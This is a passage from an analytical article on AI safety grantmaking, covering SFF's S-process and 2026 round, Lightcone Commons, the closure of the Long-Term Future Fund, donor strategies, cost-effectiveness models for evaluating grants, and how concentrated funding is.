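Averages also give recommenders a reason to exaggerate. If Ana doubled all her scores, the lab's averages would rise to 20, 18 and 16, and the lab would get $100,000 instead of nothing. Doubling them would change nothing in the S-process, because the software compares Ana's scores only with her other scores. She could still cheat by hiding her enthusiasm for an applicant that Ben was likely to fund and spending her own share elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, thinks people can game the system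 somewhat, but not without being obvious.

SFF now combines the two methods. Besides the human recommenders, it has a Synthetic Mean Recommender, which scales their curves to give everyone equal influence and then averages them. The synthetic recommender's share of the total grew from 9 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the methods can differ in what they recommend for the same organisation. Of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.56 million came from three recommenders in one track. The synthetic average added nothing, though perhaps only because the institute already had so much from individual recommenders. FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average, so it probably had many moderate supporters and few strong ones.

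The same feature means that a sceptic cannot block a grant by giving it a low score. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute and notes that two recommenders publicly disendorsed it. If they were right that the grant was a mistake, this was a small case of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead when any one of several people can start it. Recommenders who object can stop a grant only by persuading the supporter or the funder to change their mind.

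### The 2026 main round

SFF's main round in 2026 tested the process with far more money than before. SFF recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, while the estimate had been $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder explains only part of the excess, because Tallinn's share alone exceeded $28 million.

| Source of the recommendations | Recommenders | Estimate | Result |
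|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | No separate estimate | $10.40M |

Freedom Track recommenders accounted for about $10.4 million each on average, and Main Track recommenders for about $2.2 million. The most likely explanation is the funders' weighting, which controls how much money each recommender directs. The result should not have been a complete surprise, because Freedom Track recommenders had already directed $13.99 million in 2025, against the same estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

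The track names are a poor guide to what the money pays for. SFF set up the Freedom Track to find projects that stop AI from concentrating power, but recommenders in any track can fund any eligible application. In 2025, applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. An applicant who takes $31.22 million to be the budget for freedom projects would probably overestimate it badly.

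The round also had problems largely unrelated to the algorithm. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises the rounds, admitted on 9 September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to process some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

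SFC therefore screened the grants again after the recommenders had chosen them. An organiser may have good reasons to refuse a grant, but a refusal at that stage wastes the applicant's and the recommenders' time. It also weakens the S-process's main promise, that one convinced recommender can get a project funded. Publishing the grounds for refusal before applications open would avoid much of this damage.

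SFF's response included an Advisory Organizations Panel. SFC invited nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. They could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC describes the panel as purely advisory, unable to decide on any grant and not officially part of the S-process. It also says its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

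Four of the nine panel members have been named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. These organisations know the field well, but at least three received SFF grant recommendations in 2025, totalling nearly $2 million. Panel members may therefore be judging groups that compete with them for the same money. SFF could reduce this concern by naming the other five and disclosing which members abstained because of a conflict of interest.

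SFF published its recommendations 23 weeks after applications closed. Three days later it withdrew one, for research by John Wentworth, whose public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Within about two weeks of the announcement, SFF had cut its recommended total by $1.45 million without itemising the change. Applicants should therefore treat even a published recommendation as provisional and avoid signing a lease or hiring someone because of it.

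*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the round's recommenders, describes the experience as bad for both applicants and recommenders. But it estimates that SFF's decisions achieve over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. This is one person's impression, written before the final announcement, but losing even a quarter of the value would be equivalent to wasting about $16 million of the 2026 total.

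Lack of time is a large part of the problem. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* describes two SFF rounds in which working well beyond the required hours still left no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously. The software that combines recommenders' estimates can't improve the ones made in a hurry.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses SFF's S-process. SFF's rounds begin with a funder and a group of recommenders, while Lightcone Commons is open to many funders at once. These funders can follow its evaluators, bring their own or choose organisations directly. They can join or leave at any time and, according to Lightcone Commons, don't have to commit anything in advance.

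The funders take turns too, which helps them share the cost of projects they all like. Suppose two funders each want a group to have $200,000 in total. If they act separately, they may give it $400,000 by accident, or each may wait for the other and the group gets nothing. On a shared platform, each can see that the group needs less once the other has paid.

Applicants answer four basic questions about the work, the people, the use of the money and the practical details, and can revise their answers later. Individuals can apply directly, whereas SFF requires them to find a charity to receive the money on their behalf. The platform also imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so people don't have to write the same proposal twice.

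Lightcone Commons charges 5 per cent on top of the grants, 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for the evaluators, with lower rates for very large funders. On the roughly $45 million expected in the first round, the full rates would be $1.35 million for the platform and $900,000 for the evaluators. Each of the 15 evaluators confirmed by 1 November would receive $60,000 if they shared the money equally. Paying evaluators gives them a reason to spend more time on applications.

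Evaluators also have an incentive to recommend more spending, because they earn a percentage of the money that goes through them. Someone who spends a month discovering that a popular organisation is badly run, and persuades everyone to hold the money back, may earn nothing. A fee for each careful review, whatever its conclusion, would avoid this. The weighting gives funders some protection, since they can stop following an evaluator whose recommendations turn out badly.

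Lightcone Commons is meant to make grants much faster. It originally planned a round every three months and now aims for one a month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace early in 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. In urgent cases, invited "direct grantors" can fund a project immediately, and the next round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to that project. Their role is much like that of SFF's Speculators.

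The first round was faster than SFF's but much slower than monthly. Applications closed on 23 August, and by 1 November, ten weeks later, the prediction site Manifold Markets reported that funders had granted it $275,000. SFF took 23 weeks. The second round is due to close in mid-December. Monthly rounds will also be hard on evaluators, who would have little time to check new applications or learn how earlier grants had turned out.

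Lightcone Commons adds fewer new opinions than its list of evaluators suggests, because three of them, Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, were SFF recommenders in 2024 or 2025. An applicant they turned down at SFF may meet the same doubts at Lightcone Commons. Funders who want a second opinion can bring in evaluators with a different background.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

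The Long-Term Future Fund was an older solution to the same problem. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it pooled donations to make small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. Anyone could donate without choosing recipients or joining a simulation.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026, after its yearly giving had fallen sharply. The outgoing managers said part of the reason was institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. A charity must take extra care with such grants because it has to show that money for a person or company serves a charitable purpose, and because the law limits its lobbying. This takes about as much work for a $20,000 grant as for a $2 million one, so the burden is greatest for a fund that makes small grants.

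EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to reply in six to eight weeks, but warns that replies are currently taking longer. Several of the old fund's managers plan to continue part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an earlier spin-off. Pending applications moved to the first Lightcone Commons round, and Lightcone waived its fees on the money that came with them.

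A full-time head may speed up decisions, but the new fund belongs to the same institution and will still make grants to individuals, so some of the friction may remain. By 1 November the fund had published no grants. It has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year, which will give donors their first chance to judge whether the change has helped.

### Which route suits which donor

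A donor with $10,000 has too little for most advisers. Longview's private funds require more than $100,000, Coefficient looks for partners who give over $250,000 a year, and Lightcone Commons asks funders to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. The donor can still use other people's research for free. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports how a rerun of its simulation would have allocated more money. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 more if the simulation had included another $5 million, and $1.21 million more if it had included another $15 million.

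Choosing one organisation from such a list and checking that it still needs money takes an evening. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* advises small donors to do only as much checking as is worth their time. For someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, 20 hours of research is worth $1,000, a tenth of a $10,000 gift. A donor who would rather not choose an organisation can give to a Manifund regrantor or the Transformative AI Fund, though the regrantor is easier to assess now because their past grants are public.

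For a donor with $1 million, Lightcone Commons is a good default. At the full rate, about $952,000 would go to grants and $48,000 to fees, much less than an employee would cost. The donor can follow two or three evaluators who disagree, so that one person's blind spot is less likely to affect every grant. Longview is better for someone who wants personal advice and expects to give at least $1 million every year. It may also make sense to give about $100,000 through a regrantor who works in a country or research area that the larger grantmakers know poorly.

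A donor with $100 million a year should hire its own grantmakers. The full 5 per cent fee at Lightcone Commons would be almost $5 million, enough for 19 employees at $250,000 each, although a funder that large would get a lower rate. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, so four people might be enough in principle. Grantmakers at a new foundation would take longer to reach that amount, because they would have no existing colleagues or files to help them.

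Hiring grantmakers also adds people to a field that is short of them. Giving all $100 million through existing grantmakers would lengthen their queues, whereas training four new ones would also help other funders. In the first year, while the team is forming, the donor could give perhaps $30 million through Longview, Lightcone Commons and the Alignment Project. The rest can stay in a donor-advised fund for a few months, unless one of these routes has strong grants that would otherwise go unfunded.

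Even with a full staff, such a donor should leave some decisions to others. Four people cannot review a thousand small applications, but the donor can fund BlueDot or several regrantors to do it. The staff can then examine a random sample of the results each year and move money towards the people who chose well.

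## Judging a single grant

Whichever route a donor picks, somebody has to read each proposal and decide whether to fund it. A hypothetical training programme might ask for $200,000 to give 20 people three months of supervised AI safety research. The grantmaker has to work out what the programme would change, how likely it is to succeed, who else would fund it, what the next dollar would buy, what harm it could do, and how anyone could tell afterwards whether it had worked.

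A project's theory of change is an account of how it would achieve its aim. Here the participants would learn to do research, some would find jobs in the field, their work would reach an AI company or a government, and it would make a catastrophe less likely. If each of those four steps has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 24 per cent. Writing the steps down also helps a grantmaker spot the weakest one, which might be finding jobs if there are too few for the graduates.

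The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists a clear theory of change and the applicant's track record among its criteria. But the fund will accept a vaguer case if the project looks good enough. It also accepts a low chance of success when success would matter a lot, as with a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but might adopt.

A grant can also be worth making for what funders learn from it. ARM Fund gives the example of Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, which its team was the first to support, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, gives a larger example in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), where a funder spends $1 million now to resolve doubts about a $10 million grant next year. Suppose the $10 million grant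 is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as the funder's ordinary grants. Without a study, making it is worth $10 million of ordinary grants on average. If a study could show which it was, the funder would make the grant only if it was good and otherwise spend the money as usual, which is worth $15 million on average. The study therefore costs $1 million and adds $5 million of value.

### Other funders and the next dollar

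If another funder would have paid for the training programme anyway, the grant only frees that funder's $200,000, and the donor's effect is whatever that money buys instead.

A grantmaker who takes this too far will wait for everyone else to pay first. Stein-Perlman calls waiting uncooperative and generally bad, although he doesn't know how funders should split costs. Funders can often avoid the problem because each has a recognised niche.

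A grantmaker should also be suspicious of a proposal that nobody else wants. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and another grantmaker who investigates carefully funds 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Only one in five of the remaining proposals is good. This is the winner's curse, because a funder is most likely to make a difference on projects that better-informed people turned down. The funder can guard against it by asking them why. It learns a lot about a proposal's quality if the reason was a bad reference from a former employee, but nothing if the reason was that the applicant works in the wrong country.

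The value of a project's next dollar can differ greatly from the average value of the dollars it has already received. A training programme that has filled 60 places with its strongest applicants may want $200,000 for another 20. Those 20 will probably be weaker, and the same mentors will have less time for each person. Benjamin Todd, a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that MATS had a strong record and could use more money, but that extra fellows probably brought diminishing returns. Grantmakers can ask applicants what they would do with half the requested amount, the full amount and double, and judge each increase separately.

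### Measuring results without an agreed unit

A funder of malaria nets can check malaria rates where it paid for nets and learn over time which of its grantmakers choose well. AI safety funders cannot learn this way, because the catastrophe they want to prevent has not happened and they cannot observe how likely it is with or without their grants.

One critic of AI governance funding argues that grantmakers have learned their methods mainly from one another, and that major funders apply no formal criteria to most governance proposals. The five largest institutional donors saw a draft, and the critic says their corrections did not change this conclusion. A written scoring sheet would make decisions more consistent and favouritism easier to catch, but it would not supply the missing evidence about results.

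Grantmakers use several substitutes for measuring safety gained. The easiest to count is the number of people who enter the field, but this gives the same credit to someone who leaves after six months as to someone who founds a research group. Researcher-years account for how long people stay, but they still measure only work done. A year spent on a useless research question counts in full unless somebody adjusts for quality.

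How much a grant reduces the probability of catastrophe is closest to what donors care about, but nobody can measure it. In the earlier comparison, $1 billion for AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by 25 in a million to save as many people now alive as the same money given to GiveWell's charities. A $200,000 grant has to lower it by 5 in a billion. A grantmaker can write that number down, but could not tell from any experience whether 5 in a billion was more accurate than 50.

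Grantmakers can avoid estimating a proposal's value in absolute terms by comparing it with a reference grant, a past grant whose value they think they understand. This works well for similar projects, such as two training courses, and badly for dissimilar ones, such as a course and a lobbying campaign. If the reference grant was worse than they thought, every judgement that relies on it will be too generous.

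Stein-Perlman puts numbers on nearly everything and bases his decisions on them. He says this suits his small team, whose members are used to estimating such quantities and can settle their disagreements. But he says most people's rough calculations are much worse than their intuition, and he thinks most grantmakers would do fine with reference grants.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed public attempt to use researcher-years came from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, in 2023. Its models estimate a programme's effect in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. They adjust each year of a participant's expected research for the person's ability and for the relevance of the topic, which they measure against research on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The benefit is the difference between two forecasts:

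$$\text{QARYs per \$1M} = \frac{\text{QARYs with the programme} - \text{QARYs without it}}{\text{cost in millions of dollars}}$$

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, which taught rationality with some AI safety content; MLSS, a machine learning safety course for undergraduates; a student group at a top university; and research stipends for undergraduates. A companion set of models covers events for professionals, including two at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

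| Programme | QARYs per $1M | QARYs gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Contest to detect hidden flaws in models | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

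The best score is about 6,000 times the worst. The estimate for the social implies that a conference party produced a year of good safety research for every $35, which is hard to believe. The estimate presumably depends on the event having slightly changed the plans of many established researchers, since small changes to senior people's plans add up. Even if it is 100 times too high, the social still scores twice as high as the student group.

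But a funder with $1 million cannot fund 190 such socials, because there are not enough conferences. The workshop produces about a ninth as many QARYs per dollar but more than twice as many in total. Stein-Perlman suggests counting the total good a grant does, because thinking in multiples of the bar can make spending money look like the goal.

The Center meant the models to support decisions, not to make them. They count only technical research, so Atlas gets no credit for anything else its participants went on to do. Readers also had trouble tracing the inputs. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the tenfold weight for a scientist over a PhD student came from. The student results are also out of date. An undergraduate who received a stipend in 2023 and then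 took a five-year PhD would finish around 2029 or 2030, and funders who now expect AGI by then would count few of the research years after that.

### How many people a programme converts

Training programmes usually report where their graduates work. MATS, for example, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker needs to know what share of alumni do this work only because of the programme. That share may be much lower, because people who apply to MATS already want to work in the field.

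Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to estimate that share for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams. If none of the people who didn't answer its survey had changed careers because of the camp, the rate was 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. The survey answers alone suggested a higher rate, but people with very good or very bad experiences may have been the most likely to reply. Arb's assessor thought 7.9 per cent the most reasonable figure and expected 5 to 10 per cent of participants in future camps to change careers because of them.

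The camp's low cost partly makes up for the low rate. Its organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. If 100 people took part, a 7.9 per cent rate would mean a cost of about $7,600 to $38,000 per new researcher. At 1.6 per cent, the upper figure would rise to $187,500.

A commenter on the Arb Research assessment converted $30,000 per new researcher into about 333 QARYs per $1 million, assuming ten years of good research from each. This is close to the Center for AI Safety's estimate for undergraduate stipends, but the commenter thought it was close to the estimate for MLSS, which was actually 19. Someone replied that 333 was much too optimistic. If each researcher costs $187,500 and contributes three years, the figure falls to 16.

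### A $200,000 training grant, worked through

The grantmaker can now put numbers on the invented programme. Assume that all 20 participants finish and half of them then do safety research. Of those ten, 30 per cent would not have done so otherwise, which leaves three extra researchers. Each stays for four years and does work worth half as much as an established researcher's. There is an 80 per cent chance that nobody else would have funded the programme. The expected gain, in years of an established researcher's work, is

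$$20 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 4.8$$

That is about $42,000 a year of research, or 24 QARYs per $1 million if one treats the units as equivalent. Suppose the funder can always pay $100,000 to keep an established researcher in the field for another year. The same $200,000 would then buy two years, so the funding bar is two years, and the programme is well above it.

The next table changes one input at a time.

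| Input (assumed value) | Low value | Years gained | High value | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (20) | 10 | 2.4 | 30 | 7.2 |
| Share who do safety research (50%) | 30% | 2.9 | 70% | 6.7 |
| Share of those who would not have otherwise (30%) | 5% | 0.8 | 60% | 9.6 |
| Years each one stays (4) | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 12 |
| Value relative to an established researcher (0.5) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 9.6 |
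| Chance that nobody else would fund it (80%) | 40% | 2.4 | 100% | 6.0 |

The programme gains 0.006 years with every input at its low value and 126 years with every input at its high value, which is 21,000 times as much. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but the range helps explain how honest people can reach very different estimates.

The table is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Only three inputs take the programme below the bar when set to their low values: the counterfactual share, the time people stay and the quality of their work. The grant is not worthwhile if the counterfactual share is below 12.5 per cent. A grantmaker with one free afternoon should therefore ring former participants and ask what they would have done without the programme, rather than check whether the organisers can fill all 20 places.

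The example assumes that the programme converts 15 per cent of its participants (30 per cent of half of them). Arb's estimates for AI Safety Camp are lower. At 7.9 per cent the programme would gain about 2.5 years and just clear the bar, and at 1.6 per cent it would gain half a year and fail. AI Safety Camp is cheaper and less selective than this programme, so a higher rate is plausible, but the applicant should have to provide evidence for it.

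The last row of the table is too pessimistic, because the calculation leaves out the money that the grant frees for other funders. If another funder would have paid, and now spends its $200,000 on work that meets the same standard, the donor has still caused two years of research. With this correction, the main estimate rises from 4.8 to 5.2, and the estimate with a 40 per cent chance rises from 2.4 to 3.6.

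### The funding bar

A funder's bar for grants depends on how much money it has and what else that money could buy. When funding fell at the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar and estimated that the new one would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year, even though those projects had not become worse.

Deciding correctly about projects near the bar matters less than it seems. Stein-Perlman compares two successes. In one, a grantmaker gets $1 million to a project 1.5 times as good as the bar, which gains the equivalent of $500,000. In the other, the grantmaker finds or starts a project ten times as good as the bar and gets it $1 million, which gains the equivalent of $9 million, or 18 times as much. Coefficient Giving has moved towards finding and starting projects, and closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could look for people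 to fill gaps that had attracted no good applications.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities it believed were "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". On that estimate, $250,000 from a new donor would do as much good as an additional $500,000 to $1.25 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

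A foundation with billions of dollars might leave such bargains to others for several reasons. Good Ventures declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff think excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. A grantee may also be unable to accept more from Good Ventures without losing credibility. A right-of-centre think tank gains from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and many groups want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. Coefficient could also be wrong about some areas. It admits that it was slow to increase its funding for technical research, and says it is glad that AISTOF was already supporting some.

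Coefficient also argues that AI safety as a whole receives too little money. That may be true, but it cannot explain the gap, because a general shortage would make Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

When a grantee caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at half, an outside dollar can bring in another dollar from Good Ventures. If the grantee does $v$ times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the donor adds $v$ directly and $v - 1$ by moving the foundation's dollar from that marginal grant, for a total of $2v - 1$ rather than $2v$. When $v$ is 1, the match adds nothing. When $v$ is 1.5, the total is 2, so a match for a grantee modestly better than the marginal grant reaches the bottom of Coefficient's range.

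Todd gives the claim some outside support. He estimated that groups Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money, and that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. His range overlaps with the lower part of Coefficient's, but it too is one person's judgement, and he was writing to encourage donations.

Outsiders cannot test the multiple, because Coefficient has published neither the opportunities it recommended to each donor nor its estimate for Good Ventures' marginal grant. Coefficient also has an interest in a high number because it wants to recruit donors, although it could have claimed more than 2 to 5. The figure is an average across donors with different advantages. For example, an American conservative can fund things that a Swiss foundation cannot.

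The claim is also a year old. Coefficient's AI giving is on course to more than double in 2026, which should lower the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant, and new money from other funders may have filled some of the gaps. Moskovitz himself put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round, which could fund organisations that Coefficient does not support. A donor who hears the claim today should ask what the three best opportunities are, why Good Ventures isn't funding each one, and what would happen if nobody did. Coefficient could test the claim better by recording its estimates now and asking reviewers in 2029 to compare the results, without telling them who funded each grant.

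### The grantmaking.ai round

Most grantmakers publish only their successes, so outsiders rarely see how many applicants fall at each stage. The grantmaking.ai round of 2026 is an exception. As Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) explains, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risk from AI, with money from a donor named Anton Makiievskyi. Three people reviewed the applications: Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has given away more than $1.5 million. Manifund relays these results:

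| Stage | Applications | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

The organisers gave out the whole $1 million, an average of $30,303 per project. If all the funded projects had endorsements, 58 other endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million. So the shortage of money decided more cases than the final judgement of quality did, unless the reviewers endorsed projects generously because they gave up nothing by doing so.

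The acceptance rate is not unusual for an open call. The writer Scott Alexander's grants programme, which covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications (6 per cent), according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The programme rejected some applications because it could not evaluate them in enough depth.

The grantmaking.ai reviewers must have had the same difficulty. One grantmaker has estimated that judging a typical application properly takes at least five hours of interviews and references beyond reading the form, and that without this work the average grant would do more harm than good. At five hours each, the 438 applications that survived screening would have taken each of the three reviewers 730 hours, or 18 working weeks. The organisers wanted decisions by 28 July, 15 days after the priority deadline. The 91 endorsed applications alone would have taken each reviewer almost four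 weeks.

The organisers tried to make up for this by publishing most of the applications and inviting anyone to comment. They set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. Public comments can bring in facts that three reviewers would miss, but they can also lead reviewers to copy one another. The organisers considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it. Next time they could collect scores privately before opening the discussion, which would show how often comments changed a reviewer's mind.

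Grantees must post public updates every quarter. The organisers published a retrospective on 14 August, too early for the projects to have produced much. A second retrospective a year after the grants would be more informative, especially if it also followed some of the 58 endorsed projects that were not funded. The organisers have not announced another round of grants.

### Grants that could do harm

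A failed grant normally wastes its budget. In AI safety it can also increase the danger, and a well-intentioned project with competent staff can do this as easily as a careless one.

A grant can do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. The training programme might give participants skills that an AI company then uses to build stronger models. Suppose it sends one extra person into capability work, for the same four years and at the same quality as the others. With the 80 per cent factor for other funders, that adds 1.6 years of capability research. If a year of it does as much harm as a year of safety research does good, the programme's value falls from 4.8 to 3.2. If it does three times as much harm, the value falls to zero. Some people in the field would object that one more engineer hardly changes the pace of a company with thousands, while safety researchers are scarce enough for each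 to matter. This objection is reasonable for training programmes, but weaker for grants that fund a new method, which every company could copy.

Policy grants can polarise a debate. A campaign that wins attention by attacking one political party may lead the other party's voters to support its bill and the first party's voters to oppose anything similar for a decade. The number of supporters is therefore a poor measure of such a campaign's success, and a funder should ask how its opponents will respond. SFF refuses to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate. This policy addresses the risk, but it also lets SFF's organisers reject messages they merely dislike.

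The third danger is making weak safeguards look stronger than they are. If a nonprofit develops a test for deceptive models that catches only clumsy deception, a company may cite a pass as proof of safety, and regulators may become less vigilant. The test would then do more harm than having none. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring the nonprofit to publish what the test cannot detect, and by making sure companies cannot stop the nonprofit from reporting a failure.

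A grant needs more checking if it could do harm. Stein-Perlman argues that when the worst outcome is wasted money, busy grantmakers should sometimes fund a promising project after little investigation, because turning down a great project is also a loss. He makes an exception for projects that could do serious harm, and he is wary of plans that rely on giving power to someone of doubtful character.

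A small error about the chance of harm can reverse the decision. For example, a political campaign with a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm has an expected value of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the true chance of harm is 7 per cent, the expected value is −0.5. No grantmaker can tell 5 per cent from 7 per cent for such a campaign, so it makes more sense to change the plan, perhaps by starting in one state or consulting people from both parties, than to refine the estimate. Asking other funders first also guards against the unilateralist's curse.

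### Finding out whether a grant worked

A grantmaker can define success most easily before paying. For the invented programme, the grantmaker could write down that at least ten participants should be doing safety research by the end of 2028, including three who had other plans. Without such a record, the grantmaker and the grantee can later count whatever went well as success.

A fairer test would be to award places at random among applicants of similar quality, then compare those who got places with those who did not. On the assumptions above, 50 per cent of participants would enter the field, against 35 per cent without the programme. With 20 people in each group, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Detecting it reliably would take about 170 people in each group, or more than eight cohorts of the invented programme. MATS has several cohorts a year, each of around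 100 fellows, so it could do this much sooner.

Later funding shows that a project impressed other funders, not that it made AI safer, though grantmakers often rely on it to judge a grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Timaeus, a research group that got its first money from four Manifund regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won Coefficient's $160 million grant. The regrantors, who had put in about $143,000, evidently spotted something that a much larger funder came to value, but they cannot take credit for all $160 million. Richardson makes a more modest claim in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, that the Manifund grant sped up the research by months. He works for Manifund and calls his own judgements low-confidence.

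Independent evaluations cover grantmakers more often than single grants. Giving What We Can examined two funds in 2023, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It gave the Longview fund its top rating and planned to allocate half of its own Risks and Resilience Fund to it. The evaluators read Longview's public statements, some internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. They also looked at Longview's other grantmaking, because they expected donations to the fund to free up money for those other grants.

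This was a useful check on how Longview made decisions, but an ordinary donor could not have done it, since much of the material was private. The check could not establish how much the grants had reduced the risk, because there was no way to measure that.

The evaluation is no longer much help in choosing a fund, because the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and Longview is closing the other, the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors contributed to the fund, and it has granted over $3.5 million since August 2022. Outsiders have even less information about Longview's private funds, because Longview sends the reports on them directly to their donors. One adviser has publicly endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its fund for digital sentience, and admitted they had not looked closely at the second.

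Longview plans to publish a final report on the Emerging Challenges Fund later in 2026. If it compares what staff expected from each grant with what the grantee did, including the failures, donors will have better evidence about Longview's judgement than they had in 2023.

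## Dealing with dependence on a few funders

Even careful grantmakers misjudge some proposals, and the applicants they wrongly turn down need another funder. A small AI safety project can now try several, but a research group that needs $10 million a year has very few options, because Coefficient Giving directs more than half of the philanthropic money that the field expects in 2026.

### Measuring concentration

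In Manifund's table, the funders with a figure for 2025 gave about $566 million in total, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72 per cent. Coefficient expects to give $1 billion in 2026, or 54 per cent of a total of $1.85 billion.

The largest share doesn't reveal how the other funders split the rest. Economists who study markets therefore use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

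$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is funder $i$'s share of the total. A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. For 2025, the terms below stand for Coefficient, Longview, SFF, Macroscopic and everyone else:

$$H_{2025} \approx 0.522 + 0.011 + 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.54$$

For 2026, they stand for Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and everyone else:

$$H_{2026} \approx 0.292 + 0.018 + 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.33$$

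Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18, and AI safety philanthropy is well above that threshold in both years.

The improvement depends on money that may not arrive, since the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is only Manifund's estimate. The table also counts organisations separately even when they share a funder. Dustin Moskovitz supplies $29.03 million of SFF's main round as well as most of Coefficient's budget.

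| Calculation | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2026 as listed | 54% | 0.33 |
| 2026 without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 |
| 2026, adding Moskovitz's SFF money to Coefficient's | 56% | 0.35 |
| 2026 with both changes | 64% | 0.44 |
| 2026 without the OpenAI Foundation, and with Longview and Macroscopic giving only what they gave in 2025 | 72% | 0.53 |

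In the last row, concentration has hardly changed since 2025. Coefficient's $1 billion is also a forecast, and a shortfall would lower its share. The rows that add Moskovitz's SFF money slightly overstate his share, because some of Coefficient's budget comes from other donors.

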